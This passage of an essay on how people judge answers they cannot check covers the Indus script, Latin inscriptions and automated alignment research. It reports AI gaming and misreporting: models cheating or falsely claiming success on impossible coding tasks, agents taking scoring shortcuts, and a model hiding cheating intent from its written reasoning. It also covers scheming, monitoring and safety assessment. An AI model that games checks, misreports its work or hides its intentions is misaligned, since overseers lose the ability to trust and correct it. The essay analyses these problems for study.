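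Other estimates are hard to compare because they measure different things. The *Factbox* lists an official forecast that productivity will be 4% lower in the long run, and another institute's estimate that output per person was 2% to 3% lower by 2023. Economists also revise their estimates. In a revised abstract, Bloom and colleagues kept their figure for the whole economy but narrowed the estimated loss of investment from 12–18% to 12–13%.

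More years of data may not help much, because each year also brings new events that affect countries differently. A record of past forecasts doesn't avoid the problem either. Around the time of the vote, economists predicted that Brexit would cost about 4% in the longer term, and Bloom and colleagues judged such forecasts accurate over five years. But they compared the forecasts with their own estimate of a 4% to 6% loss by 2021, so anyone who rejects that estimate can reject their judgment too.

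### An ancient script and a missing document

The people of the Indus civilisation, in what is now Pakistan and northwest India, carved signs on stone seals. On 24 November 2026 Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced that he had deciphered the script with Claude's help and could read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) explains why his claim is hard to check. A typical inscription has about five signs, nobody knows what language the people spoke, and there is no text that gives the same message in a known language. Some researchers doubt that the signs are writing at all.

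Raj's method assumes that most signs stand for whole words and that many seals contain names and titles. Claude guessed what each sign depicts, such as a fish, and matched it with words in Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda. It then judged that Old Tamil produced the most suitable names. As a control, Raj and his collaborators repeated the process with the signs scrambled.

The information architect Harsha Garlapati ran Japanese through the same code and found that he could "read" a seal in that language too. This is a serious problem for the decipherment, because a method that also produces readings in the wrong language can't show that Tamil is the right one. It doesn't completely refute the decipherment, since Tamil might still fit the whole collection much better than Japanese does. But even that might only mean that the method suits Tamil names.

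Adkins (2026) writes in *Cracking the code* that every ancient language deciphered so far needed an anchor, usually a bilingual text or a known related language. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece, in 1952 without a bilingual text, and the language turned out to be Greek. His system soon passed a good test on a tablet he hadn't used. The tablet had drawings of pots beside the words, and the text beside a three-legged pot read "tripod" in his system. Other words correctly described pots as having four handles, three or none.

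A similar find could settle the Indus question, but it may have crumbled long ago or never have existed. Asko Parpola, who has studied the script for decades, has proposed readings for about two dozen signs. In March 2025, he called further progress very difficult in *Most recent iteration of the same claim*. Waiting for a later check does little harm here, since nobody is hurt by not knowing what a seal says, but that check may never become possible.

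Other historical questions are much easier to check. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) describes an AI model trained on Latin inscriptions. Researchers can test it on inscriptions that historians have already dated. On average, its dates fell within 13 years of the historians' ranges, and it chose the right Roman province out of 62 about 72% of the time.

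Aeneas also estimated the disputed date of the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements. It favoured AD 10 to 20 but gave some probability to the last decade BC. According to Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*, these two ranges reflect the disagreement among experts. Aeneas learned from dates that historians had assigned, and its score measures how closely it matches them. If historians misjudged a whole class of inscriptions, it would probably repeat the mistake and still score well. Its estimate is a reasonable summary of the evidence, but it can't settle the date.

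### Asking a different question

People can sometimes replace a question they can't check with a related one they can. For example, an old program may have no full specification, but if an AI system translates it into another programming language, people can check whether the two versions do the same thing.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes how AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq into Lean. The company could define a correct translation once and have a computer check every case. People spent about two working days on the project, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand. However, a faithful translation preserves any mistakes in the original.

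Amazon's developers do something similar with Cedar, software that decides who may access what. According to de Moura (2026, *Lean*), they wrote a model of it in Lean, about a tenth the size of the working program, and compare the two on about 100 million random tests every night. The smaller model is easier for a person to review, but the comparison can still miss mistakes that appear only on untested inputs or that both versions share.

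A program can leak a secret key through tiny differences in its running time, and a proof that its output is correct won't reveal this. Philipp therefore required the encryption code to pass two tools that check for timing leaks. This gave the agents a clear pass-or-fail test to work towards, but passing shows only that those tools found no leak.

Governments can replace some policy questions with ones that a trial can answer. To study whether a wage subsidy would raise employment across the country, they can offer it in randomly chosen towns and compare employment there with employment in the other towns. The trial shows what happens when one town has the subsidy and its neighbours don't. If subsidised firms take customers from firms in the next town, employment will appear to rise in the trial but may not rise when every town has the subsidy.

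The Indus script allows a restatement too. Researchers could cover one sign on each newly excavated seal and ask an AI system to predict it. A good score would show that the system had found real patterns in the order of the signs, but not that it could read them. Someone can likewise learn that *u* usually follows *q* in English without knowing any English words.

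## What can be done where no method of checking applies?

People can't turn every question into one they can check. The companies that build AI systems plan to use them to help judge whether later systems are safe, and many people already ask chatbots what is right and wrong. In both cases a wrong answer could be as convincing as a right one, and nobody has known correct answers to compare it with.

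### When AI studies the safety of AI

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), examines a common plan for automating this research. AI agents and human researchers study whether the next generation of AI is safe. If it is, that generation helps to study the one after it, and people gradually do less of the work. Each round produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system isn't scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if no AI system tries to sabotage the research.

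Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, are crisp because experts reliably agree on whether the result is correct. Others are fuzzy because nobody can state exactly what makes an answer good. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, which almost everyone gets right. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Safety assessments depend on these harder tasks because researchers can't give a powerful AI system the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as its answers to honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker systems, and then judge how much these reveal about what it would do.

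Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose a system's work contains 100 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They find 100 mistakes and miss 100. If training removes the ones they found, 10 obvious and 90 subtle mistakes remain. Reviewers who catch each kind at the same rates would now find 18 and miss 82, so the mistakes they see would fall by 82% but the mistakes they miss would fall by only 18%.

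AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal the test's purpose to the system being tested. Agents can produce far more work than people can, so reviewers may hurry. Eventually, the agents' arguments may rely on concepts that no person can understand.

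AI models already give false reports on difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. The testers could recognise these failures because they knew that no honest solution existed, but someone reviewing research on an open problem doesn't know whether one exists.

### Ten reassuring papers

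Even if every piece of research is sound, somebody has to combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next system isn't scheming, and that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

A hypothetical example shows how much the shared theory could matter. Suppose people initially put the chance that the system is scheming at 20%, and each paper's method gives a reassuring result 90% of the time for a safe system and 30% of the time for a scheming one. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results lower the chance of scheming to about 1 in 236,000.

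Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is false, and that if it is, the methods reassure people just as often about a scheming system as about a safe one. After the same ten results, the chance of scheming is about 2.4%, more than 5,000 times as high. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly change that figure. One paper that didn't depend on the theory would be much more useful, but people may not know which assumptions the papers share.

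Science usually recovers from shared mistakes. In the 19th century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and they abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Nobody suffered much from the delay. An over-optimistic safety assessment is different, because people might discover the mistake only after releasing a system that does catastrophic harm. This argument is strongest for systems powerful enough to stop people from correcting the mistake, since people can still learn from the failures of weaker systems.

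### The case for starting with testable research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) considers many of the same problems and is more hopeful. He distinguishes research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to raise a score. Much of biology and physics has no single score, but experiments and mathematics still expose bad ideas. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range speculation about the future, people can only think and argue, and their record of reaching agreement is much weaker. Relativity took a great conceptual leap, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

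Carlsmith thinks that much alignment research resembles biology or physics, and that AI systems could soon do a great deal of it. People could then use this research to improve how they evaluate the conceptual part. For example, they could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well, to try to reproduce those results with the model's help. If some method of questioning the model reliably led the physicists to the right results, that would be a reason to use it on questions whose answers nobody knows. Researchers could also use planted flaws, as in the test Leike described, to measure whether AI assistance helps people find mistakes in philosophical arguments.

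His immediate goal is an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, which is easier than making a superintelligence safe. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build one without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he acknowledges that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement. He notes that people may not get a second attempt after a flawed safety assessment, whereas a failed experiment in ordinary AI research wastes time and money.

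### What automated researchers have achieved

Since Carlsmith wrote, AI agents have done well on alignment problems that have a score. In an experiment that Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes, a weak model taught a stronger one, much as people may have to teach systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

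$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

The best possible score here is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five more days, for about $18,000.

The methods the agents found didn't always work elsewhere. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics but only 47% on coding, and another helped on mathematics but made coding worse. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a trial of one of the leading methods on a commercial Claude model. The method improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. Some agents also found shortcuts. On the mathematics problems,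 one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train small models out of ten faults, including deception and flattery. For all ten, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the model on a test the agents hadn't seen. A group of 28 experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best of those ideas on all seven. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, as the agents could.

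A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent retrained the same model to try to get a better score by chance. The true rate may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, screened the code beforehand and judged which suspicious cases were cheating. A kind of cheating that it tends to overlook could have passed every stage.

The study also contains a small example of why combining results is hard. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed a model's general abilities, but their samples were so small that, on a test of following instructions, a method would usually fail only if the score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, but the score fell for every one of them, and for five it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. If the methods were harmless and the results independent, all ten scores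 would fall about once in 1,000 times. The results weren't independent, because the ten cases involved only five models, but even five falls out of five would happen by chance only once in 32 times. The methods therefore probably did some harm, which a reader who saw only the ten passes would miss. Chen and colleagues reported the drops and said that their check could rule out only a collapse in ability.

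### Where the two sides disagree

Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, offered several grounds for optimism. Anthropic's models became much better behaved in automated audits during 2025, after fairly simple changes to their training. He also argued that, to make a superintelligence safe, people only need an AI system that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research. Experts could understand its work because it would be in their own field. If people could eventually have solved the problem, such a system could solve it too.

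He acknowledged that the audits are imperfect and that researchers can still read what today's models produce, but won't always be able to. His team had also made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. But he thought automated research might not have to wait for that work to succeed, because researchers had already found ways to measure progress in many areas.

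Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, replied in a comment on the post that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. A field that relies on copies of one model, or on a few similar ones, loses much of that protection. He also argued that people can't set the fuzzy judgements aside and check them separately, because an agent that writes code for an experiment makes dozens of small choices about what to measure, what to plot and which patterns to mention. Leike agreed that shared errors were a concern, but expected people to keep reviewing the important results for some time and correct such errors when they found them. He thought most of the small choices didn't matter much.

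Both sides agree that AI can do research that can be scored reliably, and that nobody has solved hard fuzzy tasks. They disagree about whether human review can catch the judgements that matter before people act on them. Leike assumes that experts can check work at their own level. But Carlsmith points out that people assessing a colleague's research usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. They may not have good reason to think this of an AI system, so its work could be harder to check than a colleague's work of the same quality.

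The experiments support giving AI systems alignment research that has a good measure of success. They provide much less evidence about letting AI write the safety assessment, since neither tested that kind of judgement, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to hard-to-supervise work. A better test would use finished research projects that the model hasn't seen. People without the relevant expertise would try to reach the right conclusions with the model's help, and experts who know how the projects turned out would score their conclusions. Bowkis and Carlsmith both propose versions of this test, though they disagree about the likely result. A good result would strengthen Leike's case, although finished projects may be easier to judge than the ones that matter most.

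### Should anyone take a moral answer on trust?

Suppose someone asks a friend whether it is wrong to eat meat. The friend says yes without giving reasons, and the person believes her and stops eating meat. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, notes that many philosophers find this odd, although nobody objects to trusting a friend about whether animals can suffer. Philosophers call a moral claim given without reasons pure moral testimony. Taking moral advice is different because the recipient thinks critically about what the adviser says.

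Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined an app that answers moral questions as easily as Google Maps gives directions. Relying on a map seems reasonable, but many people would feel something was wrong with relying on the moral app, even if its answers were right.

One explanation is that there are no moral truths for the app to report. But someone who believed that should stop making moral judgements, whereas the usual objection is that people should make their own. Another possible explanation is that reliable moral experts are hard to identify, which is true, but people have similar reasons to doubt their own moral judgement.

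Hills thinks the problem is a lack of understanding. A person who understands why an action is wrong can explain the reasons and apply them to a similar case, while someone who merely believes the app may be able to do neither. She adapts Kant's example of a shopkeeper who gives customers the right change. If he does it only because somebody told him it was right, he isn't acting for the reasons that make it right. Howell is more concerned about character. A person who has learned from an app that it is right to give money to the poor may feel no desire to do it, and the belief may be unconnected to the rest of what they think and feel.

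Other philosophers defend deference. Karen Jones describes a man who is committed to opposing sexism but often fails to recognise it. When women tell him that another man's behaviour is sexist, Jones thinks he should believe them even if he can't see why. Julia Markovits compares moral testimony to medical advice. A patient who takes a drug because a doctor recommends it seems to do the right thing for a good reason. Paulina Sliwa argues that many of the examples of deference seem odd only because the person deferring doesn't know something basic, such as whether it is wrong to kill innocent people. Not knowing this is troubling, but asking somebody is a sensible way to find out.

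Critics and defenders of moral deference disagree less in practice than they appear to. Hills accepts that some people would do better to follow someone else's judgement than their own, and Brick, in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, notes that defenders of deference often call it less than ideal. Fileva (2023), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, argues that a moderate objection to deference is right but all the major explanations of it fail, including those based on understanding and virtue.

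### Deferring to AI about right and wrong

This debate is mostly about what people should do if they have a reliable adviser. With an AI system, they first have to find out whether it is reliable. When the women Peter listens to explain a case to him, he can sometimes see that they are right, so he has a reason to trust them about cases where he can't see this for himself. Users could test an AI system in the same way on moral mistakes they come to recognise. But on questions such as the moral status of animals, thoughtful people who have heard all the arguments still disagree, so they can't agree on which of a system's answers count as successes.

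Models can reason well about ethics without settling which answers are true. A moral philosopher writing in Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* considers them extraordinarily capable at some kinds of moral reasoning. Philosophers can recognise a good argument on either side of a question, so a model's skill at producing one is only weak evidence that its conclusion is true.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that some AI systems have proved reliable enough to count as authorities, but that even their answers should add to a person's own reasons rather than replace them. A doctor might give great weight to a system's diagnosis but still consider a symptom the system didn't know about. On moral questions, where no system has a comparable record, an AI's answer should carry less weight.

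People may not weigh the answers this carefully. In one experiment reported in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), participants discussed a moral dilemma with a language model that gave good reasons for its recommendation, no reasons, or absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, though absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. Participants apparently noticed ridiculous advice but otherwise accepted whatever seemed good enough, a test that many subtle mistakes would pass. Rice University's *'A natural fit'* reports that Howell now regards a moral app as a real prospect, so these habits could soon matter more.

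### Suspending judgement

Someone who can't check an answer can suspend judgment. This has almost no downside when no decision depends on the answer, as with the meaning of an inscription on an Indus seal. But someone unsure whether they should eat meat still has to eat something, and will act as though one answer were true.

A company that can't tell whether a new AI system is safe can decline to release it. The good the system would have done is then lost, and competitors may not wait. Carlsmith considers such restraint extremely important, but he worries that long industry-wide pauses would be hard to achieve. Suspending judgement also wastes any information in the AI's answer. If the system is right somewhat more often than chance, people can shift their estimate slightly toward its answer without accepting it.

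### Treating the answer as a suggestion

An AI system can propose an idea, and people can accept it only as far as they find the argument for it convincing. This lets them benefit from a good idea even when its source is unreliable. It also answers much of Hills's objection to moral deference, because they end up with reasons as well as a verdict.

People sometimes think they understand an argument when they only find it agreeable. Hills's account of understanding suggests a simple test. After reading an AI's argument that it is wrong to break a particular promise, a person can close the conversation and consider a case that differs in one important fact. If they can't say whether the conclusion still holds, and why, they have probably deferred to the system without realising it. Passing the test doesn't show that the argument is right, since people can also understand and apply a bad one.

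This approach requires people to reject, or at least set aside, every correct answer whose reasons they can't follow. Those could include the most valuable answers, if AI systems far surpass human understanding of some subjects. It also takes time, so it is least useful in an emergency.

### Splitting the question

Suppose an AI system says that a country should ban cages for hens. Biologists can study how hens behave in cages, and economists can estimate how much a ban would raise the price of eggs. People can then narrow their disagreement to how much the hens' suffering matters compared with the price, though they still can't look up the answer to that question.

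Splitting a question can also create false confidence. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims, and nine are each 99% likely to be true while the last is 60% likely, there is only a 55% chance that all ten are true. Checking the nine more carefully could never raise that above 60%. In a safety assessment, the weak claim may be a judgement that an experiment on a small model reveals something about a much larger one. The debate methods described earlier have the same problem when they reach a small claim that people can't judge.

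People also have to put the parts back together, which becomes unmanageable when there are too many. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results that people could read closely. A separate agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those results, and the more it got right, the better the summary would score. This would save a great deal of reading. But a summary would score well by preserving the original conclusions, so if those share a mistake, a faithful summary will repeat it.

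### Looking at how the system reached its answer

In an example from Carlsmith, a police officer believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob doesn't seem capable of inventing so much detail. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

Researchers can read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. One of the cheating agents in Chen's experiment wrote that another attempt was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which made its intention clear. But written reasoning can mislead. Carlsmith cites research in which developers trained a model not to express bad intentions in its reasoning, and it kept cheating but hid the intention. Developers who want to use written reasoning as evidence therefore have to avoid training models in this way.

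Interpretability research examines the calculations inside a model. Researchers have used it to catch a model working backwards to decide what kind of false answer to give, while its written reasoning gave a different impression. Leike reports that Anthropic used interpretability methods to estimate how much its models' behaviour depended on noticing that they were being tested. The company then removed some training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to notice tests, and the final model was less aware of tests and better behaved.

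These tools take a lot of expert work, and even perfect ones might show only that a system is sincerely trying to give the right answer, not that the answer is right. Doctors who bled patients with fevers were mostly sincere, but the treatment was still harmful. Internal evidence is better for disqualifying an answer, for example by showing that a model would have given the opposite answer to a user with the opposite opinion.

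### Relying on honesty learned elsewhere

Developers can also train a system to seek and report the truth on questions that people can grade, and hope that it does the same on questions they can't. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, suggests that graders reward an agent for updating on evidence and identifying important uncertainties, and avoid questions on which they already have strong opinions. For example, asking how a change to student loans would affect university enrolment is better training than asking whether guns should be legal, because graders are less likely to reward the agent for agreeing with them.

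Clymer proposes testing the agents by withholding everything published after 2020 and seeing whether they could forecast events and rediscover important results. When developers faced a question such as whether to release a model, they would consult several agents with slightly different training. He argues that the agents need only be better than the people who would otherwise decide.

This could be very valuable if it worked, because people could use answers they had no other way to evaluate. It also requires the most trust. An agent may have learned only to seem reasonable to graders, like the model in the earlier example that admits ignorance only where people can catch it bluffing. Consulting several similar agents gives limited protection, since they may all have learned the same thing. Clymer accepts that developers would first have to rule out serious misalignment. Readers of his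 post objected that an agent's goals could drift during long research projects, and that subtle errors are much harder to detect than obviously poor work.

Even if a system honestly reports its moral beliefs, graders can't train it to have true ones without deciding which moral beliefs are true.

### Choosing actions that don't depend on the answer

People sometimes need a good decision more than they need the answer. Reversible actions are safer when an answer may be wrong, as the rule for waiting showed. A company that is unsure about a new AI system could restrict what it can do, keep people in charge of consequential steps and expand its use gradually. These limits would make the system less useful. Good behavior under them would also be only weak evidence of what the system would do with more power, because a scheming system would have a reason to behave well until the limits were lifted.

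Another approach is to look for an action that does fairly well whichever answer is true. Suppose an AI system concludes that the suffering of fish doesn't matter morally, and a government has to decide what to do about fish farms. The table gives invented figures for the total harm from each policy.

| Policy | Harm if fish suffering matters | Harm if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 100 | 0 |
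| Require farms to stun fish before killing them | 30 | 2 |
| Close the farms | 20 | 20 |

Stunning has the lowest expected harm whenever the probability that fish suffering matters is between about 3% and 64%, though it would never be the best policy if ministers knew whether that suffering matters. If the AI's argument persuaded them to lower their estimate from 40% to 10%, they should still choose stunning, so they wouldn't need to settle whether the argument was right.

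The figures contain moral judgements, because someone has to compare the suffering of fish with the livelihoods of fish farmers. Ministers can try other figures and see whether the choice changes. If stunning is the better choice under most of the figures that reasonable people propose, the disagreement matters less. Some decisions allow no compromise. A doctor with one donated heart and two dying patients still has to choose between them, even if an AI system gives an opinion about who deserves it more.
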